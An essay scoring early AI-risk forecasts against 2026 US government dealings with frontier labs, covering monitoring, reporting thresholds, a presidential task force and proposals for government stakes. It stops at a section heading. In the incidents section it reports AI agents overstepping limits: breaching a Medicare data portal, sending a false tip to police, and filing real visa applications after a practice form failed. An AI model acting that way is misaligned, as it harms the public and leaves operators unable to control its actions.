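# How well early AI risk writing anticipated government relations with frontier labs

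## The early forecasts and how they can be scored

Writing about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) predates most of the companies that now build it. Between about 2000 and the end of 2019, a small group of philosophers, economists, lawyers and independent researchers tried to work out what would happen if machines matched and then surpassed human intelligence. Some also asked what governments would do as that point approached. These writers expected states to watch the most promising projects, seize some of them, put AI to military use, keep research secret and race one another.

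By December 2026, these expectations could be compared with what had happened. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, had become large businesses that governments had to deal with. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek are among the best known. The early writers had seen little of this. DeepMind started in 2010. OpenAI was announced in December 2015, and Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog essay published within days, quoted the lab's co-chair Elon Musk as preferring many AIs to a small number. Anthropic was founded in 2021. Most of the forecasts therefore refer to "projects" in general, or to Google and Facebook.

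### Why a state would care

Most of the early reasoning relies on two concepts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to do almost all the intellectual work that people can do. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability once AI systems do the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still.

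Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises were that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. One defeater would be a nuclear war. Another, which brings governments into the argument, would be active prevention, "perhaps by legal, financial, and military means".

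Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends largely on whether each improvement is as big as the last. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, ability grows as 1.1ⁿ and increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead shrink from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, which is Chalmers's own illustration of diminishing returns, ability never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point, however many generations follow. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he still found one plausible. Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* (2015) quoted two people who disagreed. The economist Robin Hanson held that innovation is too widely spread for one project to outrun the world, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity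 might block further gains.

Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Stuart Armstrong applied this reasoning to state behavior in a 2011 extended abstract. They accepted that automated weapons such as drones do not upset the balance between great powers, because a state that lags slightly can still deter with older weapons, including nuclear ones. An intelligence explosion would be different because it would speed up the invention of everything else. If research ran fifty times faster (a hypothetical figure), a six-month lead would equal twenty-five years of ordinary progress, which might let the leader safely disarm a nuclear rival. Leads that long are common; the first five nuclear powers, for example, tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. States that distrusted one another would therefore have strong reasons to push research forward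 and "to ensure government control over systems capable of producing an intelligence explosion".

Shulman and Armstrong make all of this conditional on states taking the potential of AI seriously. The whole chain depends on that condition, because an official who does not believe in an intelligence explosion has no reason to seize the company that might start one.

### The main texts

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* for an academic volume on global catastrophes. In his 2006 draft, he said he could find no major works on AI risk to cite. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit in Palo Alto that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described the institute's aim as reducing the risk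 of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's chapter is more about AI itself than about government. On political strategy, he advised that raising a hundred million dollars would be vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) addressed the politics directly and examined where the history of nuclear weapons was a poor guide to intelligent software. Shulman's abstract with Armstrong continued that work and added a formal model of a race between states. When the abstract went online, a reader asked in a comment whether a corporate arms race also deserved consideration, and mentioned IBM.

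Two essays from 2010 introduced the subject to new professions. Chalmers, writing for philosophers, reported a conversation with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. McGinnis (2010), writing for lawyers in *Accelerating AI*, thought the fears about AI were overblown and effective regulation was impossible in a world of competing states, since restraint would empower "the worst nations on earth". He wanted the US government to fund civilian research into "friendly" AI, meaning AI that would not endanger people.

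The economist James Miller wrote in *Singularity Rising* (2012) that the military stakes might lead countries to race even if they understood the danger, because the first with an obedient superhuman AI could shut down its rivals' projects. Brian Tomasik wrote *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, last revised February 2016) for people deciding which charities to support. The essay, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, says there is a decent chance that governments will build AGI first.

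Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, brought the subject to a wide public with *Superintelligence* (2014), which Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended. Brundage noted that the topic had previously appeared mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. He admired the book but found its chapters on society "lucid, but fairly abstract", which makes them harder to score. Bostrom returned to strategy in a 2017 paper on the effects of AI developers openly sharing their science, code and plans.

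In February and March 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, published two blog posts on the danger of superhuman machine intelligence, which he judged to be "probably still decades away". In the second, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to observe progress and to require safeguards. Dataconomy covered it as a call for regulation in *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). Altman thanked those who had read drafts of the post, "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Within a year Altman was co-chair of OpenAI.

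By the end of the period, some researchers were writing about the subject for government. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017) at Harvard for the research arm of the US intelligence community, and drew on the histories of nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is a research agenda and contains more questions than predictions.

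### From a sentence to a proposition

Hardly any sentences in these texts can be scored as written. Many are advice, which cannot turn out false. For example, Altman wrote that companies should periodically show regulators their current capabilities. In the same sentence he added a forecast, in parentheses, that governments which get serious about superhuman AI "are likely to out-resource any private company".

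After finding a forecast, the scorer restates it as a proposition with an actor, an action, a condition and a date. Many of the early forecasts are conditional forecasts, which predict that something will happen if a stated condition is met first, so leaving out the condition would change the claim being scored. The scorer then gives the forecast one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
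|---|---|
| Borne out | The condition held and the actor did what the forecast describes, within any date given |
| Borne out in part | The actor did something weaker or narrower, or a different actor did it |
| Contradicted | The condition held and the time allowed ran out without the action, or the opposite happened |
| Condition not yet met | The event on which the forecast depends has not happened |
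| Too vague to score | Informed readers could not agree on what would count as failure |

Tomasik's essay is a good test because it makes a blunt prediction: "At some point the US military would confiscate the project from Google or Facebook". The predicted actor is the US military, so a takeover by a civilian department would be a near miss. Confiscation means taking a project from an owner who has not agreed to give it up, so a contract or a purchase of shares would not count. An earlier version of the essay named Goldman Sachs instead of Facebook, so the companies are evidently examples, and any private American project should count, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

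The conditions are harder to find. Tomasik assumed that the militaries of powerful countries are not "very naive" and that the US military is not already secretly ahead. He then listed three ways private research might escape nationalization, which here means transfer into state ownership or direct state operation. The intelligence explosion might come before anyone foresaw it, the developers might stay hidden long enough, or they might move to a country where nobody could take them over.

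Tomasik's forecast gives no date. The US military had confiscated no frontier lab by 6 December 2026, so a forecast of confiscation "by the end of 2025" would be contradicted, provided that his conditions held, and one "by the end of 2050" could not be scored yet. Tomasik wrote "at some point", so the forecast could still come true but can never be shown false. The verdict is too vague to score, and only because the date is missing, since the meaning of "confiscate" is clear.

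A sympathetic reader might try to fix the sentence by replacing the date with an event, such as "once a private project comes close to AGI". The verdict then becomes "condition not yet met" or "contradicted", depending on how close one thinks the labs of 2026 had come. Tomasik's text contains no criterion for deciding that.

Another way to score the forecast is to read "at some point" as a constant yearly chance. Ten years passed between Tomasik's last revision and February 2026. If the chance of confiscation was 20 percent a year, the probability of ten years without one was about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰). At 5 percent a year, it was about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). The decade without a confiscation is therefore strong evidence against a yearly chance of 20 percent but little evidence against 5 percent. Even so, the test is weaker than these figures suggest, because the chance can hardly have been constant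 when the private projects of 2016 were nowhere near the ability that Tomasik had in mind.

A few lines later in his essay, he also made a softer prediction. He thought it reasonably likely that governments would ultimately control AI development, "or at least partner closely with Google". This forecast needs to be scored separately, and a scorer would first have to define how a close partner differs from an ordinary customer.

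### Forecasts with probabilities

Meteorologists have a stricter method. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a score for forecasts that come with a probability. For a single yes-or-no event its usual form is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident, completely wrong one scores 1.

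A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose two writers in 2016 considered whether the US military would confiscate a private AI project by the end of 2025, and one gave a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.3 (both numbers are invented). It did not happen, so the first writer scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and the second (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. A third writer who answered 0.5 would have scored 0.25 whatever happened. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. It also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the true chance is q but announces p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Forecasters average the score over many events because one score proves little, and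 the second writer may have been lucky.

Early writers on AI almost never gave numerical probabilities. They wrote "likely", "probably" and "at some point". If an event doesn't happen, a forecast that called it "likely" has a squared error of 0.30 if the word is read as 0.55, and 0.81 if it is read as 0.9. A scorer who picks the number after the outcome is known is therefore also choosing the score. Conditional forecasts can be scored only if the condition came about.

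Chalmers is a rare exception, but his case shows that even a stated credence may be hard to score precisely. He put his confidence in human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". His score will be below 0.25 if it arrives by then and above 0.25 if it doesn't, but his wording doesn't allow a more exact figure. He added that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but gave no probability. Both statements concern the technology. He also reported the consensus at West Point on what the US government would do, again without a probability.

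### Hazards of scoring old forecasts

Anyone who scores these texts in 2026 knows what has happened so far, and that knowledge affects how they read them. After years of contracts between labs and governments, a scorer may be tempted to decide that "partner closely" was Tomasik's real prediction and "confiscate" a flourish. The best protection is to decide what each text predicts from its wording alone, before comparing it with events.

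How a forecast scores also depends on when it is judged. In June 2023 Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quoted a passage from *Superintelligence* about intelligence agencies and called it politically naive. But Bostrom had made his forecast conditional on "a common belief among prestigious scientists" that superintelligence might be just around the corner, and Carrigan did not ask whether that condition had been met. A judgment that looked safe in 2023 may or may not need revision three years later. Carrigan's other objection depends less on timing because it concerns a premise of the forecast. He thought Bostrom was wrong to picture technology firms as outside the national security apparatus to begin with.

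A scorer can also misjudge a forecast by relying on an author's most vivid sentences, which are the ones people remember and repeat. Bostrom wrote that a sufficiently advanced project "could then be promptly nationalized." Within a page or two, he also warned that officials might miss an intelligence explosion altogether, that the subject might become disreputable, and that political leaders might ignore sound advice from their own agencies. On its own, the nationalization remark looks like a bold prediction, but in context it is one of several possibilities he listed. A scorer can avoid this mistake by collecting everything an author wrote on a given point and scoring the tame statements along with the striking ones.

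The ten texts are not independent forecasts. Chalmers thanked Shulman for comments, and Tomasik cited Shulman, Chalmers, McGinnis, Altman and Bostrom. Agreement among them may show only that they read one another. Altman also wrote one of the texts, a blog post that Amodei helped to edit, and both men went on to run frontier labs. Anyone scoring that post must therefore judge it partly by Altman's and Amodei's own later dealings with governments.

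Near-certain forecasts can make an average score look better than it should. A prediction in 2013 that military agencies would pay for AI research would have been worthless, because, as Tomasik remarked at the time, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA was already funding a good deal of it. Ten correct forecasts at a probability of 0.95 score 0.0025 each. Adding the failed forecast at 0.8, which scores 0.64, still leaves an excellent average of 0.06. A fairer test gives the early writers credit only for forecasts that were better than those of an ordinary observer who knew nothing about intelligence explosions and simply expected governments to treat AI as they treat other strategic technologies.

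Some conditions make a forecast even harder to prove wrong. Altman's prediction applies "when governments gets serious" about superhuman AI. If governments never outspend the companies, a defender can say that they have not become serious yet. Scoring the claim therefore requires a sign of seriousness other than the spending itself, such as a law, a new agency or an order from a head of government.

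## Whether governments would notice and monitor the labs

A government has to know about a project before it can seize, fund or restrict it. Bostrom discussed this in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, in the passage that Carrigan later called naive. He observed that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking hard for promising AI projects in 2014, presumably because almost everyone thought superintelligence was remote. Once prestigious scientists commonly saw a "substantial chance" that it was near, he wrote, the world's major intelligence agencies "would probably start to monitor groups and individuals" doing relevant research. He gave no date, but his forecast implies that the agencies would start monitoring after scientists became convinced.

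Bostrom thought the difficulty of monitoring would depend on its aim. An agency that only wanted to keep track of the leading project might need to follow just the few projects with the most resources. Stopping all unauthorized work would take far more monitoring, because small groups and individuals could also make some progress. He expected whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) to be easier to detect because it would need a lot of physical capital. He wrote that AI research "requires only a personal computer" and that some of the theory requires only pen and paper. He suggested monitoring people, since an agency could identify most of the capable researchers with a long-standing interest in AGI.

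Shulman and Armstrong reached a similar view in 2011 while considering arms control. A nuclear weapons program needs rare radioactive materials and large specialized equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout a country. Tomasik thought an intelligence explosion might even arrive before anyone had foreseen it, which would be worse.

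### From the personal computer to the data center

Bostrom's assumption that AI research could be done on a personal computer was fair when he was writing. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image classifier that started the boom in deep learning, in five to six days. They used two graphics cards made for gaming, so no outsider could have identified the project by its equipment.

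In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published measurements of how language models improve with size. They found that a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the compute used in training, provided that developers also enlarge the model and its data. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11 percent, and cutting it by another 11 percent requires ten times more again. Improvement had become predictable and extremely expensive, so any company that wanted to lead had to keep buying chips, first by the thousand and then by the hundred thousand.

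In 2023, the US government set 10²⁶ operations as the level at which it began to require reports on training runs. A home computer with a powerful graphics card performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of that size would take it about 32,000 years. A data center capable of 10²⁰ operations a second would take less than twelve days at its theoretical maximum, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed.

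The largest AI data centers are too big to hide for long. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data center then operating, had 946 megawatts of IT power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If Epoch, a private research group with no legal power to demand information, can rank the biggest sites, an intelligence agency can find them.

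Artificial intelligence thus came to resemble Bostrom's picture of brain emulation, in which a project's capital needs make it easy to notice. His claim that AI research requires only a personal computer is wrong for the leading projects, but he was right that watching the few best-resourced projects may be enough to follow the leader. Readers who quote the passage for the personal computer tend to leave out that second remark. Shulman and Armstrong did slightly better because they listed hardware among the inputs, though they did not expect it to become large, specialized and easy to find. Whether that makes a treaty verifiable is a separate problem. Away from the frontier, the old assumption still holds to some extent, since one person at home can modify a model that somebody else has paid to train and then released.

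### Reporting by order, then by consent

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defense, to require reports on large AI models and computing clusters. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and total power. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the order fell well short of seizure but made large models and clusters "subject to exceptional state visibility".

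The arrangement ended when Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule by then.

Even if the order had survived, its threshold would have become less useful. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, by then the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The 2023 model rule would not have required reports on these, even though some had advanced the frontier. The cluster rule would probably still have identified the data centers. Officials can learn from a large cluster who the serious competitors are and where they work, but much less about what their models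 can do.

The government depended on the labs' consent to test their models. After the 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department set up a US AI Safety Institute, which in August 2024 signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic giving it access to major models before and after release. That autumn, it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for dangerous skills in areas such as biology and hacking. The agreements were voluntary, so they outlived the order. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by mid-2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to evaluations. The Cairo Review notes that the department took down the web page announcing these three agreements soon after posting it, and interprets this as a sign of how sensitive the subject had become.

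By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A lab has more reason to disclose a weakness to technical testers than to people close to a president, and under a voluntary scheme it can stop disclosing them.

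California still requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days of discovering them, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argued that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. But the act also uses the 10²⁶ threshold to define a frontier model, and its definition of a critical incident mostly involves death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so much of what went wrong in 2026 was too small to qualify.

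### An intelligence chief takes the chair

The closest match to Bostrom's forecast came on October 4, 2026, when Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The director oversees the US intelligence community. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

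The task force's mandate is much wider than monitoring. Trump asked it to coordinate federal policy to maintain America's lead in AI and benefit the public. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, described Clayton's new job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that it also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability"; the others are cybersecurity and infrastructure, and biosecurity and dual-use applications.

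The planned reporting system does resemble monitoring. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, wrote that Michael would build a channel for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Yet there was no discussion of new laws or rules at the same meeting, and Clayton's group was concentrating on what it could do with current law, according to Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*. A company that failed to report would therefore anger some powerful people, but it is unclear which federal rule it would have broken.

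The same is true of the accord that preceded the task force. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it on September 29. Trump has called it "morally binding". In early December the six companies accepted deadlines under the accord. By December 31 each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

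### Incidents that governments heard about late

Through all these channels, governments learn only what a lab knows and is willing to share. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". OpenAI was among the most closely watched companies in the world at the time and had a testing agreement with the US government, but that agreement covered its models' abilities and did not show the Australian government what its agents were doing.

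The two dates do not show how much of the delay passed before OpenAI knew of the breach and how much passed before it reported it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic case from the same summer in which both periods are known. In July, a model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police objected to the delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Better logging inside the lab might therefore have shortened the delay by weeks, whereas a stricter duty to report would have shortened it by days.

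In another case, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a State Department form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the government's website. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published voluntary guidance on incidents in training and testing. It defines a control incident as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if no one outside the company is affected. It also treats near misses as worth sharing. To address the delay before a lab learns of an incident, it advises labs to keep tamper-resistant logs and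 reconstruct what their agents did. Hoefer sees a drawback to this candor, because a frank report can be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer.

Tomasik's sudden jump is too vague to score as a forecast, because he said only that it might happen and no outcome could contradict that. A wholly unforeseen explosion has become hard to imagine now that a presidential task force and several bills in Congress deal with advanced AI. A narrower surprise remains possible, in which a lab makes a large advance internally and officials find out months later. The Cairo Review lists this "loss of visibility" among four developments that could push Washington toward taking direct control. The draft SAFE AI Act would reduce the risk by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes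 it as the strongest of three frontier AI bills, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### What made officials look

Bostrom named scientific opinion as the trigger, and in 2023 scientists did voice concern about AI. Hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of leading labs signed a statement that year ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). But the statement was about how bad the danger was, while Bostrom's condition is about how soon superintelligence might arrive. The best evidence on timing is a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023, the month of Biden's order. In aggregate, the 2,778 AI researchers surveyed gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent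 chance by 2047. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether 10 percent is a "substantial chance" that superintelligence is around the corner.

Public AI products are as good an explanation for governments' attention in 2023 as the scientists' warnings. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people, including legislators, had tried it before the scientists signed their warnings. The two came too close together to separate their effects.

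Compulsory reporting in the United States ended in January 2025 because the presidency changed hands, not because scientists' expectations had collapsed. Bostrom expected regulation to depend on persuading political elites, but he expected monitoring to follow from scientific belief alone. In the United States, monitoring depended on politicians too.

Official attention returned in force in 2026, and demonstrated capabilities and embarrassing incidents explain more of that year than scientific opinion does. Anthropic judged that its Mythos model surpassed people at some hacking tasks and gave it only to selected companies and organizations, so officials were not reacting to a product in general use. According to The Cairo Review, Mythos was the main reason that AI dialogue was under discussion at the US–China summit in May. An executive order on voluntary pre-release access followed in June.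 In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about security flaws (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force took its first "action" because of the visa applications, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026).

Bostrom's monitoring forecast was partly correct. The US government watches the leading labs, and its intelligence chief now chairs the body in charge. But a civilian department began the work, the first compulsory scheme lapsed after fifteen months, and most of what officials know comes from the companies. This assessment covers only open monitoring in the United States, because secret surveillance of the labs, by American or foreign agencies, would leave little public trace. Carrigan's complaint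 that Bostrom placed technology firms too far outside the security apparatus is partly justified here. Bostrom imagined agencies searching for researchers who might be hard to find, but by 2026 the labs had signed testing agreements with the government and sent their chief executives to the White House.

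## Whether governments would take over the labs

Officials who know about a powerful private AI project can leave it alone, regulate it, buy its services or take it over. Several early writers expected a takeover or thought one would be easy. By December 6, 2026, no government had nationalized a frontier lab. The United States had acquired a tenth of a chipmaker, and President Trump had talked about public ownership of part of the AI industry but had not announced a stake in any frontier lab.

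### The argument and its versions

The argument for expecting a takeover has four steps: advanced AI becomes decisive for national security; the government learns this while the leading project is still private; the government has the legal authority, money and skill to take over the project; and it does so. The last step also assumes, though the early texts rarely say so, that officials would rather own the project than get what they want from it by easier means.

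A reader may find every step plausible and still overestimate the chance of a takeover. The steps are that AI becomes decisive, the government notices, the government is able to act, and officials prefer ownership. If each has an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of a takeover is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

Bostrom's version, in the passage Carrigan quoted, is the most cautious. He wrote that "sufficient progress could then be promptly nationalized", but he did not say that governments would do this. In his next sentence, he added that if political elites took the risk seriously, they might instead regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas.

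Tomasik made a blunter forecast in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He expected confiscation because he thought it unlikely that the militaries of powerful countries would let AI research "proceed in private indefinitely". He admitted that the federal government is fairly slow and incompetent with computers, but he thought that the NSA and DARPA were exceptions, and that the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET (the research network that preceded the internet) showed what Washington could do when it tried. Those three examples are evidence that a state can build a new technology, but the government did not confiscate a leading private project in any of them. It paid for the work from early on and hired companies and universities to do much of it.

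Altman's 2015 prediction that governments would "out-resource" private companies doesn't involve seizing them. The companies could keep their property and fall behind. Tomasik correctly quoted the line as agreement that governments would probably dominate AI development, but the two men described different routes. A government could outspend the labs with a large enough budget, but it would need a law to confiscate them.

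Few early writers argued directly against nationalization, but several held views that weigh against it. If Hanson was right that no single project would outpace the rest of the world, governments would have no one decisive project to seize. McGinnis wanted the government to fund civilian research, which assumes that civilians keep doing it. The fear of a foreign lead that Chalmers heard at West Point is also a reason to avoid a takeover, if officials expect a takeover to slow the work.

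### What Washington did, and what it only discussed

The US government's purchase of a stake in Intel in August 2025 made public ownership of AI companies easier to imagine. The government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised into shares. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier, it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. In *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, Masnick (2026) treated both deals as steps toward state ownership of industry. The deals differ in a way that matters for AI. The government gained a large financial interest in Intel but little control, while at US Steel it gained control over some decisions without buying the company.

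Trump raised the idea of the US government taking stakes in AI companies while talking to reporters on Air Force One on June 5, 2026. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as wanting to make the public "a partnership in this revolution".

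The plan had come from OpenAI. Altman first pitched it to the administration in early 2025, Tech Times reported, and in April 2026 the company published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI would donate shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing. Offering shares to a government is very different from having a project confiscated by the military, even if the government ends up with shares in both cases.

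BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), a Reuters story, relayed a Financial Times report on July 2 that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), which carried CNN's account, adds that each leading American AI company would put 5 percent of its shares into a government vehicle modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. A deal that size would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported the idea.

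Four days after the Financial Times report, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that the company and the administration had not talked about a stake. In October, Anthropic instead committed 5 percent of its shares, or more if it reaches certain revenue targets, to a public-benefit fund, as *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) reported. Musk urged Anthropic to give shares to the public and pledged SpaceX stock to every American child. *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not answer when asked whether its shares would go directly to Americans.

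On November 1, when government stakes were still only an idea, Kyrylenko (2026) objected in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that they would concentrate still more power in Washington. On November 19 Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest stock offering ever, and Scripps News reported its value in *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). At that value, 5 percent of the company is worth $75 billion. The offering also gave many new shareholders a reason to oppose a takeover on poor terms.

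Senator Bernie Sanders went much further than Trump or Altman. Under a bill he released on June 18, AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their stock into a sovereign wealth fund. The president would appoint a seven-member board, subject to Senate approval, to run the fund and vote its shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders wanted the public to be able to stop developments that would harm it, including decisions that would destroy many jobs. The bill would also bar the fund from bailing out AI companies.

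McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, gave an estimate of $7 trillion for the fund. The fund would own half of the companies, which implies that they are worth $14 trillion, about sixteen times OpenAI's March valuation. A 5 percent payout would come to $350 billion a year, or roughly the $1,000 per person that Sanders promised. But the fund could not sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. The other shareholders would receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Those dividends would depend on profits, and Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies were not yet profitable.

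Roll Call said the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and it had not become law by early December. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn also mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had used the same phrase in a 2025 bill, in a list of options for officials to study. The Cairo Review interprets Blackburn's wording as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems right. Congress had enacted neither bill by December 2026, and requiring officials to study nationalization is much weaker than ordering them to carry it out.

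Altman no longer sounded sure that governments would dominate. Answering questions on X around the start of March 2026, he wrote that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that nationalization did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. He favored close partnership between governments and the companies. Altman ran one of those companies, so he had a stake in the outcome, but his forecast matches what happened over the following nine months.

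Some foreign governments became part owners of frontier labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. Both funds bought small stakes alongside private investors, and neither purchase put a lab under state control. Scoring the early forecasts on government ownership alone, without considering control, would wrongly count these investments as a success.

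### Whether governments outspent the companies

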